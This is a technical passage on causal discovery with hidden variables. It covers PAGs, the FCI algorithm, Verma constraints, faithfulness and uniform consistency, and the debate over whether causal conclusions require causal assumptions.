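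Two DAGs without hidden causes, and with unrestricted or linear-Gaussian mechanisms, are observationally indistinguishable exactly when they imply the same conditional independences. Ghassami and colleagues point out that this no longer holds with hidden causes or cycles, where the joint distribution can contain information that its independences do not capture. In linear-Gaussian models with feedback, for example, two graphs can imply the same independences but generate different sets of distributions. Observational data could therefore distinguish between some of the graphs that Jahn and colleagues put in the same class.

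## Hidden common causes

Without causal sufficiency, two dependent variables may be joined by an arrow in either direction, by a latent confounder, or by both, as in Models A to D. Logs of past decisions are a common case, because the person deciding may have known things that nobody recorded. We continue to assume faithfulness and no feedback, and can still draw some causal conclusions.

### Graphs that leave out the hidden variables

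Infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables can imply the same independences among the measured ones (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017, *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*). Analysts therefore usually draw only the measured variables and represent a hidden common cause of $X$ and $Y$ with a bidirected edge, $X \leftrightarrow Y$. This edge has an arrowhead at each end, so $Z$ is a collider in $X \to Z \leftrightarrow Y$, and the usual d-separation rules still apply.

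Equivalent graphs of this kind can differ in which variables are adjacent, as in the example of the lottery for training places. There, the independences could not reveal a direct arrow from the lottery to employment because the path lottery → attendance ↔ employment is an inducing path. Every variable between the ends of an inducing path is a collider and also a direct or indirect cause of one of the ends, so no set of measured variables can separate the ends.

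A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) removes the ambiguity by joining every pair of variables that no set of measured variables separates, so equivalent MAGs always have the same adjacencies. But arrows have a weaker meaning in a MAG. The arrow $A \to B$ means that $A$ causes $B$, perhaps only through other variables, and a latent confounder may also affect both. Two variables have at most one edge between them, and the edge is $A \leftrightarrow B$ only if neither causes the other.

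The partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents a Markov equivalence class of MAGs, as the CPDAG does for DAGs. An arrowhead or tail appears in the PAG if every MAG in the class has it, and a circle marks an edge end where the MAGs differ.

| Edge in the PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or indirectly. A latent confounder may also be present. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they have a latent common cause. |
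| A o→ B | B does not cause A. A may cause B, a latent confounder may join them, or both. |
| A o–o B | The independences do not settle either end. |

PAGs can also contain plain lines, which indicate that the records cover a selected group. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) gives the example of a trial of a useless drug with unpleasant side effects. The sickest patients on the drug suffer most and drop out, so the treated patients who remain are healthier than the controls, and the drug appears to work. From here on we assume no such selection.

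### The FCI algorithm on four variables

Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, constructs a PAG from conditional independences. Park and Lee (2026) run it on four variables in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. We can imagine the variables as measurements of many fields: hours of irrigation ($A$), sunshine ($B$), soil moisture ($C$) and crop yield ($Y$). The only independences are between irrigation and sunshine, and between irrigation and yield given sunshine and moisture.

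1. FCI joins every pair with an o–o edge, then deletes the edge between any two variables that some set separates. This removes $A$–$B$ and $A$–$Y$, leaving $A$–$C$, $B$–$C$, $B$–$Y$ and $C$–$Y$.
2. The set that separates $A$ from $B$ is empty, so $C$ must be a collider between them. FCI draws $A$ o→ $C$ ←o $B$.
3. Meek's Rule 1 still applies, because $C$ would otherwise be a collider between $A$ and $Y$. FCI draws $C \to Y$.
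4. The edge $B$–$Y$ remains. Any set that separates $A$ from $Y$ must contain $C$, to block the path through moisture. But conditioning on $C$ opens the longer path $A$–$C$–$B$–$Y$ at $C$, so $B$ has to block it. Conditioning on $B$ does block it, so $B$ is not a collider there and has a tail on its edge to $Y$ or on its edge to $C$. In the first case $B$ causes $Y$, and in the second it causes $C$, which causes $Y$. FCI draws $B \to Y$ either way.

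So moisture and sunshine both affect yield. The circles at $A$ and $B$ remain because the data cannot show whether irrigation affects moisture or merely shares a hidden cause with it. The same is true of sunshine.

Step 4 uses a discriminating path and has no counterpart in the rules for DAGs. Two MAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures, and agree on whether $B$ is a collider whenever the same path is a discriminating path for $B$ in both. Zhang also shows that FCI's original rules find every arrowhead that all MAGs in the equivalence class share but miss some of the shared tails, and adds rules that find the rest.

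These guarantees apply when FCI has correct information about independence, but in practice that information comes from statistical tests. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, point out that FCI runs so many tests that some dependent pairs will look independent by chance, and FCI then deletes edges it should keep. They also tried a heuristic called LV-Dumb, which learns an ordinary DAG as if there were no latent confounders and converts it into a PAG. LV-Dumb can never produce a bidirected edge, but in their simulations it often came as close to the true PAG as methods designed for hidden variables.

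### When the data rule out a confounder

The example of a car that may have a flat battery or a broken starter motor shows how passive data can establish a cause even when hidden variables are allowed. Suppose that unrecorded bad weather also stopped some cars from starting, and slowed traffic. Among cars that did not start, those with good batteries would then be more likely to have been in bad weather, and so their drivers would be more likely to be late. But in the data, the battery's condition is independent of lateness once we know whether the car started, so there is no such confounder.

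The arrow from the failure to start to lateness also cannot be reversed or replaced by a confounder. In either case the failure to start would be a collider between the battery and lateness, and flat batteries would be uncorrelated with lateness across all cars. They are correlated, so the failure to start must cause the lateness. The second fault is needed to show that the failure to start is a collider between the two faults. If only one fault were recorded, its independence from lateness given the failure to start would also be compatible with the failure to start causing the fault.

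Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, call this pattern a Y structure. Its two upper arrows are less informative. Corroded wiring might both drain the battery and stop the car, so the file shows only that the failure to start does not cause the flat battery. Inferences from the pattern also assume no selection bias, although *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that an extended version can rule out selection bias too.

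Mani and colleagues' proof relies on a broader statement, that no arrow in a PAG can hide a confounder. The fields example shows that this is too strong. The arrow from moisture to yield rules out a hidden confounder such as soil type, because if soil type affected both, conditioning on moisture would connect irrigation to yield through the soil. But the arrow from sunshine to yield can hide a confounder such as altitude. If sunshine affects moisture directly, altitude could influence both sunshine and yield without breaking either of the two independences.

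An arrow that excludes a latent confounder is called visible. Under Park and Lee's test, $X \to Y$ is visible if and only if there is a variable $Z$, not adjacent to $Y$, such that either an edge from $Z$ has an arrowhead at $X$, or a path of colliders leads from $Z$ to an arrowhead at $X$ and every collider on it has an arrow to $Y$. Visibility matters for predicting interventions. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019) provide a complete algorithm for computing effects from a PAG in *On Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*.

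### Verma constraints

FCI uses only conditional independences, but a graph with hidden variables can also imply equalities that are not conditional independences. Evans and Richardson (2015), in *Smooth, identifiable supermodels of discrete DAG models with latent variables*, consider family income in childhood ($X$), education ($E$), military service ($M$) and later income ($Y$). The arrows are $X \to E \to M \to Y$, and unrecorded motivation $U$ affects both $E$ and $Y$.

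The only independence is that of $X$ and $M$ given $E$. Nothing separates $X$ from $Y$, because conditioning on $E$ or $M$ connects them through motivation and conditioning on neither leaves the chain open. The graph nevertheless restricts how $Y$ can depend on $X$. The observational distribution is

$$P(x,e,m,y) = P(x)\,P(m \mid e)\sum_u P(u)\,P(e \mid x,u)\,P(y \mid m,u).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(x)\,P(m \mid e)$ leaves $P(e \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,e,m)$ on the left. We then sum over $e$. On the right, the terms $P(e \mid x,u)$ add up to 1 for each $u$, which gives

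$$\sum_e P(e \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,e,m) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(y \mid m,u).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so the left-hand side, which involves only measured variables, must have the same value for every $x$. This is a Verma constraint. Robins found it in 1986, and Verma and Pearl found it independently a few years later. If the graph is causal, both sides equal $P(y \mid do(m))$.

The invented figures below satisfy the constraint. The two middle columns give the share of people with a high later income among those who served.

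| Family income | Share with a degree | High later income: degree, served | High later income: no degree, served | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| High | 60% | 55% | 30% | 45% |

At each level of education, people from poorer families do better later, because they needed more motivation to reach that level. The difference disappears in the last column, which weights the two levels by their shares among everyone from each background, including those who never served.

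Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* that adding a direct arrow from family income to later income preserves the independence but removes the Verma constraint. The two graphs are therefore Markov equivalent, but passive data can still tell them apart. If the last column contained 45% and 52%, the original graph would be wrong, but the discrepancy would not identify the missing arrow, since a direct effect of education on later income could also produce it.

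Richardson and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which family income also affects military service. No independences remain, so FCI returns an o–o edge between every pair of variables. But the Verma constraint still holds, and the table can stay the same, because none of its figures depend on how many people serve. Richardson and colleagues show that the constraint is an ordinary independence in a reweighted distribution. Dividing the joint distribution by $P(m \mid x,e)$ removes the influence of family income and education on service, as random assignment would. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent given $M$.

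Repeating this operation wherever the graph permits gives the nested Markov model. For discrete variables, its generalized independences are the only equality constraints that a hidden-variable graph imposes, according to *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026). An analyst who uses them to choose between graphs must assume a stronger form of faithfulness, which also rules out Verma constraints that hold by coincidence.

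### Equivalence in independences and in distributions

Two graphs are distributionally equivalent if they can generate the same set of distributions over the measured variables. With hidden variables, this requirement is stricter than Markov equivalence because some graphs also impose Verma constraints or inequalities.

The training lottery gives a simple example of an inequality. Suppose the lottery affects employment only through attendance, and some losers attend anyway at their own expense. Winners who attend and find work are people for whom the training is followed by a job. Losers who attend and stay unemployed are people for whom it is not. Nobody belongs to both types, and the lottery makes winners and losers comparable, so

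$$P(\text{attends, employed} \mid \text{wins}) + P(\text{attends, unemployed} \mid \text{loses}) \le 1.$$

If the two shares were 70% and 40%, winning would have to affect employment by some other route. Data can therefore refute the graph without the direct arrow, even though both graphs imply the same independences. Data that satisfy the inequality cannot rule out the direct arrow, because the graph with that arrow can also generate every distribution that satisfies it.

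Inequalities of this kind are common. In *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025) fix the causal order of the measured variables and group together graphs that can produce the same distributions over them. With three measured variables there are 15 classes, of which 5 involve inequalities and 10 can be identified by their independences alone. With four, at least 85% of the classes involve inequalities, and fewer than 10% can be identified by their independences alone. An algorithm such as FCI therefore misses much of what observational data could reveal, although the inequalities are hard to derive.

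When only two variables are measured, an arrow between them, a latent confounder, or both together can each generate any joint distribution. Even an analyst who knows which variable came first therefore cannot separate an effect from confounding without further assumptions.

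## Faithfulness and the limits of finite data

Algorithms such as FCI must assume faithfulness to infer a causal graph from conditional independences. Faithfulness is the converse of the d-separation rule: two variables are independent given a set of other variables only if that set d-separates them. An algorithm relies on this assumption whenever it deletes an edge, because it treats an independence as proof that neither variable directly causes the other. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) point out in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that researchers make the same inference when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

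Robins and colleagues cite a count of 18,300 different sets of conditional independences that can hold among four variables. If there are no hidden variables, the faithfulness assumption allows only 185 of them, one for each Markov equivalence class.

### When effects cancel

In an example from Robins and colleagues, $X$ is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, $Y$ is a later measure of disease, and $Z$ stands for all their common causes, which nobody has recorded:

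$$Z = \varepsilon_Z, \qquad X = aZ + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + cZ + \varepsilon_Y.$$

All three variables are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation of $X$ and $Y$ is $b + ac$. Let $b = 0.72$, $a = 0.9$ and $c = -0.8$, so that $Z$ makes people smoke more and protects them from the disease. The correlation is then $0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0$. Uncorrelated variables in a joint Gaussian distribution are independent, so smoking and disease are independent in the records. But setting $X$ to 1 still raises the mean of $Y$ by 0.72 standard deviations.

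An analyst who assumes faithfulness would conclude from these records that smoking does not cause the disease. If smoking and the disease were correlated, she could not tell whether smoking causes the disease, because the correlation might come from $Z$. With only two measured variables, faithfulness can help show that an effect is absent but never that one exists.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that such a cancellation is very unlikely. It requires $b = -ac$, and the triples $(a, b, c)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume. The same argument works for every linear-Gaussian model. A partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after a linear adjustment for some others, is zero exactly when a certain polynomial in the coefficients is zero. Unless the graph forces that polynomial to be zero everywhere, its solutions have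 zero volume. A graph has finitely many partial correlations, so these solution sets together also have zero volume. Coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution therefore give a faithful model with probability 1.

But engineers do not draw coefficients at random, and they often choose them to cancel. Consider a house whose heating controller reads an outdoor thermometer. Let $O$ be the outdoor temperature, $H$ the heat output and $T$ the indoor temperature, each measured from its average:

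$$H = -0.5\,O + N_H, \qquad T = 0.5\,O + H + N_T.$$

Each one-degree drop in outdoor temperature would cool the house by half a degree, and the controller adds just enough heat to offset this. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $T = N_H + N_T$, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather, as the controller is designed to ensure.

A search algorithm would therefore delete the line between $O$ and $T$. Because the empty set separates them, the algorithm would make $H$ a collider and return $O \to H \leftarrow T$. This graph is the only member of its Markov equivalence class, and it implies that turning the heating off would not cool the house. The data are faithful to this wrong graph, so checking them would not expose the mistake. An ordinary thermostat responds to the indoor temperature instead, which creates a feedback loop, but it hides the effect of the weather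 in much the same way.

Zhang and Spirtes (2003) discuss a second defence, based on stability, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. Independences that come from the graph survive small changes in the coefficients, while those that come from a coincidental cancellation do not. Regulated systems are again an exception because feedback restores the cancellation, as a thermostat does after the owner insulates the loft. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, likewise note that mechanistic relationships naturally violate faithfulness.

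### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Exact cancellation may well be rare outside regulated systems, but an analyst with a finite sample also has to worry about near-cancellation. In this table, we vary $c$ slightly in the smoking example and leave the other two coefficients alone. The effect of smoking is 0.72 in every row.

| c | Correlation of smoking and disease | People needed for the correlation to reach twice its standard error |
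|---|---|---|
| -0.7 | 0.09 | about 500 |
| -0.79 | 0.009 | about 50,000 |
| -0.799 | 0.0009 | about 5 million |
| -0.8 | 0 | no number is enough |

Only the last row violates faithfulness, but in a study of 1,000 people, the second row would look like independence about 94% of the time.

Statisticians distinguish two guarantees that a test might offer here. Suppose a test can return "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion". It is pointwise consistent if, for each faithful model taken separately, the probability of a wrong answer goes to 0 as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst-case probability goes to 0 as well. For wrong answers of "no effect", this means that for every $\delta > 0$

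$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \; \sup_{|\theta| \ge \delta} \; P^n(\text{no effect}) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the causal effect, $n$ is the sample size and the supremum runs over all faithful models with an effect of at least $\delta$. A similar condition covers wrong answers of "effect".

A researcher using a uniformly consistent test can choose a sample size in advance and know the largest possible risk of error. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the sample size she needs depends on the true model, which is what she is trying to find out. For each of the first three rows of the table, some sample size is large enough, but no single size is large enough for every such row we could add.

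Robins and colleagues prove that if there may be a hidden common cause, pointwise consistent tests exist under faithfulness but uniformly consistent ones do not. They exclude tests that never reach a conclusion. In their main example, $X$ and $Y$ are binary, and the analyst knows that $X$ came first. For any test, the proof constructs another model that the test cannot distinguish from the true one.

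Suppose first that the test returns "effect" in large samples from some model. In a rival model, a hidden variable has four values, one for each combination of $X$ and $Y$, and each value has the same probability as its combination. The hidden variable determines both $X$ and $Y$, so $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Both models have the same observational distribution, so the test returns "effect" just as often in samples from the rival, where that answer is wrong.

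Now suppose that the test returns "no effect" for a model in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent. For any sample size, there is a faithful model with a substantial effect that confounding almost cancels. Robins and colleagues make the cancellation so close that the probability of any event in the sample differs between the two models by less than a chosen $\varepsilon$. The test must then return "no effect" almost as often for the second model. A larger sample could distinguish the two models, but there is always another faithful model closer to exact cancellation. The effect does not have to shrink as the cancellation gets closer. If half the population falls ill, it can stay above six percentage points at every sample size.

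For the same reason, no procedure can produce confidence intervals that cover the true effect 95% of the time in every faithful model and eventually exclude every false value. If one could, checking whether the interval contains zero would be a uniformly consistent test, and no such test exists.

The problem can arise without hidden causes if the order of the variables is unknown. In the example of the car with two possible faults, perfect knowledge of the independences identifies the whole graph. But if flat batteries and broken starter motors have only a tiny influence on whether cars start, the correlations that fix the direction between breakdowns and lateness are too weak to measure, and the data look almost the same as if lateness caused breakdowns. Robins and colleagues show that no estimator of the effect of a breakdown on lateness is uniformly consistent, even under causal sufficiency.

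A randomized experiment avoids the difficulty. Randomization removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X$, so the effect equals the difference between the two groups. Uniformly consistent tests for such differences exist. Measuring the confounders also works if they are discrete with a fixed number of levels. Robins and colleagues add that if the confounders are continuous or have very many levels, researchers also need to assume that the relationships are smooth.

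The theorem concerns the worst case, which a Bayesian may not consider very probable. Under a fixed, smooth prior, the models close enough to cancellation to make a sample of size $n$ misleading become less probable as $n$ grows, and the posterior converges on the truth. This convergence depends on giving a reasonable prior probability to the absence of confounding. An epidemiologist who considers unconfounded data almost impossible will think a near-cancellation explains an apparent independence about as well as the absence of an effect does. Robins and colleagues report that if the prior probability of no confounding is small enough relative to the sample size, the posterior odds never become decisive.

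### Ruling out near-cancellations

One response is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes call a Gaussian distribution $\lambda$-strong-faithful to a graph if

$$|\rho(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)| > \lambda$$

for every pair of variables and every set $S$ that does not d-separate them. Here $\rho$ is the partial correlation and $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary faithfulness.

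Zhang and Spirtes prove that for any fixed $\lambda > 0$, there is a uniformly consistent test of whether the true graph belongs to a given Markov equivalence class. Every nonzero partial correlation is now larger than $\lambda$, so a large enough sample can distinguish it from zero, and there are only finitely many to check. The result also covers latent confounders, so it applies to FCI.

In practice $\lambda$ has to match the sample. Correlations have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 10,000 observations cannot reliably distinguish a partial correlation below about 0.01 from zero. The models that violate the assumption at this threshold no longer have measure zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) calculate how much room they take up in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*. They begin with three variables and arrows between all pairs:

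$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

The noise terms have variance 1 and the coefficients lie between -1 and 1, so each model is a point in a cube. Each of the six partial correlations (three with an empty conditioning set) is zero on one surface inside the cube.

- Three of the surfaces are the flat planes $a_{12} = 0$, $a_{13} = 0$ and $a_{23} = 0$, where an arrow is missing.
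- On $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$, the direct effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ cancels its indirect effect through $X_2$, as in the heated house.
- On $a_{12} = a_{13}a_{23}$, conditioning on the collider $X_3$ creates a dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$ that cancels the one from the arrow between them.
- On $a_{12}^2a_{23} + a_{12}a_{13} + a_{23} = 0$, confounding by $X_1$ cancels the effect of $X_2$ on $X_3$, as in the smoking example.

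Requiring partial correlations to exceed $\lambda$ thickens each surface into a slab. The last three surfaces are curved, so they have a larger area than a plane would, and the six slabs together fill much of the cube. Only the three planes matter to an analyst who already knows the causal order, because she can estimate each coefficient by ordinary regression.

The number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, giving up to 11,520 surfaces. The next table shows the share of ten-variable models that violate $\lambda$-strong-faithfulness when the coefficients are uniform between -1 and 1. The values in the first three rows are lower bounds, calculated from formulas that Uhler and colleagues proved. The last row comes from their simulations of 10,000 random graphs per setting.

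| Graph on ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one cause per variable after the first | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Single ring of lines | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| One cause and one effect, joined by eight parallel routes | over 99% | over 99% | at least 64% |
| Random graph, two neighbours per variable on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

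The three thresholds correspond very roughly to sample sizes of 100, 10,000 and a million. In the simulations, the share of violations rose with the number of variables (three, five and ten) and with the density of the graph.

Violations are rarest in the trees because only one path joins any two variables, so effects along different paths cannot cancel. A violation in a tree requires a weak arrow or a long path, since the coefficients along a path multiply and several moderate ones can produce a very small correlation. When Uhler and colleagues kept all coefficients away from zero, violations became much rarer in trees. This restriction made almost no difference in graphs with eight parallel routes, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones. According to Kugler and colleagues, experiments by Olko and others in 2025 found that near-violations also become more common in nonlinear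 models as the graph becomes denser.

These percentages somewhat overstate the practical damage, because a single small partial correlation anywhere in the model counts as a violation, although it may affect only one line of the learned graph. But the shares fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only adjacent pairs and limited the size of the conditioning sets. The results also depend on drawing the coefficients from a uniform distribution. There would be more violations if more of the coefficients were near zero, and fewer if more were near 1 and -1.

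Density therefore eases one problem of learning graphs from passive data and worsens the other. Denser graphs usually have fewer Markov equivalents, but their independences are harder to infer reliably from finite samples.

### Allowing for weak arrows

$\lambda$-strong-faithfulness also implausibly implies that no arrow can be weak. Zhang and Spirtes observe that a variable with three independent causes cannot have a correlation above 0.58 with all of them, because the squares of the correlations add to at most 1. By the same arithmetic, a trait with 10,000 independent genetic causes must violate the assumption at $\lambda = 0.01$.

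Spirtes and Zhang (2014) propose a weaker condition in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. They start from the fact that data can reveal some violations of faithfulness. Suppose $C$ is adjacent to both $A$ and $B$, which are not adjacent to each other. Under faithfulness, $C$ belongs either to every set that separates $A$ from $B$ or to none of them. If the data show that $C$ belongs to some of these sets but not others, faithfulness has failed, and a cautious algorithm can mark the three variables as ambiguous instead of guessing the directions of the edges.

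Given a mild condition called minimality, the only violations that can escape detection involve triangles, meaning three variables that are all adjacent to one another in the true graph. The heated house is such a triangle. Spirtes and Zhang therefore restrict their assumption to triangles. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ form one and that the arrow between $X$ and $Z$ has coefficient $e$. Then $k$-triangle-faithfulness requires

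$$|\rho(X, Z \mid W)| \ge k\,|e|$$

for every set $W$ that leaves out $Y$, if $Y$ is not a collider between $X$ and $Z$, and for every set $W$ that includes $Y$, if it is. With $k = 0.1$, an arrow of strength 0.5 must leave a partial correlation of at least 0.05, but an arrow of strength 0.01 need only leave 0.001.

The trade-off is that the procedure may miss an arrow with a small coefficient, or give no answer. When it does estimate coefficients, the estimates are uniformly consistent in linear-Gaussian models without latent confounders. This is a sensible trade for someone planning an intervention, since overlooking a negligible effect does little harm.

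The procedure is slow, however, because it searches through every possible conditioning set. According to Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, it takes on the order of $p^2 2^{p-2}$ steps for $p$ variables, or about 100 million for twenty. Wang also extends the assumption and the consistency result to non-Gaussian distributions that change smoothly. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) describes whether a version could allow latent confounders as an open question.

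It is also uncertain how much more often the weaker assumption holds. Spirtes and Zhang themselves say that it may not be much more likely to be true. Wang tries to compare how often the two assumptions fail by dividing one upper bound by another, but the result does not bound the ratio of the failure rates. $k$-triangle-faithfulness also still excludes strong effects that cancel, as they do in the heated house.

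### Faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness

Many algorithms use only variances and covariances instead of testing independence directly, so they need partial correlations to match the graph. Kugler and colleagues call this condition covariance-faithfulness. It holds when the partial correlation of any two variables given a set is zero if and only if the set d-separates them. For Gaussian variables it is the same as faithfulness, but in general neither condition implies the other. Kugler and colleagues show this with two examples, both with the arrows $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_1 \to X_3$ and $X_2 \to X_3$.

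In the first, $X_1$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $N_2$ and $N_3$ are fair coin flips worth 1 or -1. $X_2$ equals $N_2$ if $X_1 = 2$ and $N_2 - 3$ otherwise. The third equation is

$$X_3 = -3 + \mathbf{1}\{X_1 > 0\} + \operatorname{sign}(X_2)\,N_3,$$

where the middle term is 1 if $X_1$ is positive and 0 if not. $X_2$ affects $X_3$ only by reversing a fair coin, and a reversed fair coin is still fair. So $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent given $X_1$ despite the arrow between them, and faithfulness fails. Covariance-faithfulness holds, because every partial correlation is nonzero. The one between $X_2$ and $X_3$ given $X_1$ is about -0.13. Both variables depend on $X_1$ in steps, and a linear adjustment for $X_1$ does not fully remove that dependence.

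This failure matters less for predicting the effects of interventions than for recovering the graph. Setting $X_2$ to any value it normally takes leaves the distribution of $X_3$ unchanged, so an analyst who misses the arrow will still predict the result correctly. The arrow matters only for counterfactual questions, such as what $X_3$ would have been in a particular case if $X_2$ had taken the opposite sign.

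The second example is more troublesome. It is linear, with independent non-Gaussian noise terms of mean 0 and variance 1:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = 2X_1 - X_2 + N_3.$$

Substitution gives $X_2 = N_1 + N_2$ and $X_3 = N_1 - N_2 + N_3$, so the covariance of $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. This is the same cancellation as in the smoking example, so covariance-faithfulness fails. But $X_2$ and $X_3$ are not independent. For instance, if each noise term is 1 or -1 with equal probability, then $N_1 - N_2$ is 0 whenever $X_2$ is 2 or -2, and it is 2 or -2 whenever $X_2$ is 0. No conditional independence holds among the three variables, so the distribution is faithful.

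An algorithm that tests only for correlation would delete the edge from $X_2$ to $X_3$ and return $X_2 \to X_1 \leftarrow X_3$, with both remaining arrows reversed. An algorithm that uses a general test of independence would correctly keep all three edges but could not direct any of them.

Faithfulness has received far more attention than covariance-faithfulness, and Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason for this. The classical measure-zero argument concerns linear-Gaussian models, where the two conditions coincide, so it supports both equally. Covariance-faithfulness can also hold in nonlinear models, and when it does, a method designed for linear-Gaussian data still recovers the right Markov equivalence class.

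## Whether causal conclusions need causal assumptions

Every method described so far for inferring causes from passive data relies on some assumption, such as a known graph, causal sufficiency or faithfulness. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) that such assumptions are unavoidable. Her slogan "no causes in, no causes out" means that nobody can reach a causal conclusion from probabilities without already having some causal knowledge.

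### Cartwright's principle and Pearl's version

Cartwright was responding to philosophers who hoped to define causes using probabilities. In Patrick Suppes's 1970 theory, a cause is roughly an earlier event that makes its effect more probable, provided that no still earlier event accounts for the association. To apply such a definition, an analyst has to decide which other factors to hold fixed while comparing probabilities. Cartwright answers that the analyst should hold fixed the other causes of the effect, so the analyst must know some causes before using the definition to identify any.

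In the invented figures for the training programme, adjusting for motivation reduced the gap in employment from 28 points to ten. But suppose someone mislabelled the motivation column, and it really records whether people felt confident after the programme ended. Training then affects the column instead of the other way round, so there is no back-door path and the effect of training is the full 28 points, though every number in the file is the same. A date on the column would help, but only because effects do not precede their causes, which is itself a causal assumption.

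Pearl's version of the principle adds that observational studies cannot test the required causal assumption. In *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, Pearl (2018) defends this version in reply to a reader who described a researcher studying the calories in food. The researcher has measured water, fibre and carbohydrates but has never heard of fat or protein. Her regression gives water a nonzero coefficient, and the reader asked whether any method could show from the data that water contributes no calories.

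Pearl argues that causal conclusions need causal assumptions. Suppose that some criterion, applied to the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, implies that $X$ causes $Y$. We can construct a model in which $Y$ causes $X$, add hidden variables connected to both, and choose parameters that reproduce the distribution exactly. The criterion gives the same result for this model, where it is wrong.

### The argument in four steps

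The general argument runs as follows.

1. Passive data determine at most the observational distribution.
2. For any observational distribution, there are causal models that share it and disagree about the result of some intervention.
3. A method that uses only the data answers alike for all of these models, so its answer is wrong for some of them.
4. Anyone who relies on the answer must therefore assume that those models are false, and this is an assumption about causes.

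The first step generously allows an unlimited sample. Step 3 follows because the method receives the same input whichever model is true. A method can avoid error by returning "unknown", but then it has not drawn a causal conclusion.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. The rejected models have the same observational distribution as the accepted ones, so no statement about that distribution can separate them. Pearl calls an assumption statistical if it can be expressed in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and calls any other assumption causal in this context. With that definition, step 4 is true almost automatically. But the definition is so broad that a preference for models with short descriptions would count as a causal assumption, although it mentions no causes. The principle is more interesting, and easier to challenge, if it means that an analyst must know something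 about the particular system she is studying.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Step 2 rests on a theorem of Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They consider all SCMs over a fixed, finite set of measured variables, each with finitely many values. The models have no feedback but may have any amount of hidden confounding. Each model assigns probabilities at three layers:

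- observational probabilities;
- interventional probabilities;
- counterfactual probabilities, which concern what would happen to the same individuals under different interventions, such as the share of patients who would recover with a drug and die without it.

A layer collapses to a lower one, relative to a model $M$, if every SCM that agrees with $M$ on the whole lower layer also agrees with $M$ on the whole higher layer. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the set of models for which any layer collapses has measure zero.

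To make sense of "measure zero", we treat all models with the same counterfactual probabilities as a single point. Finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 specify each point, and together the points form a region with a volume. The points where a layer collapses have zero volume, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution over the region has probability 0 of being one of them. In one such exception, a fair coin sets a switch and a lamp always copies the switch, so experiments on the switch and lamp determine every counterfactual about them.

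All the exceptions concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals. The proof that a collapse never happens at the step from observation to intervention has two cases. If some measured variable in $M$ affects another, the proof uses the same kind of rival that Robins and colleagues use for two variables, in which one hidden variable sets all the measured ones. If no measured variable affects another, the rival is $M$ with an added effect that does not show up in the records.

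One of their examples shows how an effect can stay hidden. Suppose a clinic's records show that half the patients received a drug, and that half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. The drug may do nothing. But the clinic may instead have four equally common types of patient:

| Share of patients | Treated in the records | Would recover without the drug | Would recover with the drug |
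|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | yes | no | no |
| 25% | no | no | yes |
| 25% | no | yes | yes |
| 25% | yes | yes | yes |

This population produces the same records because the drug would help only patients who never get it. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

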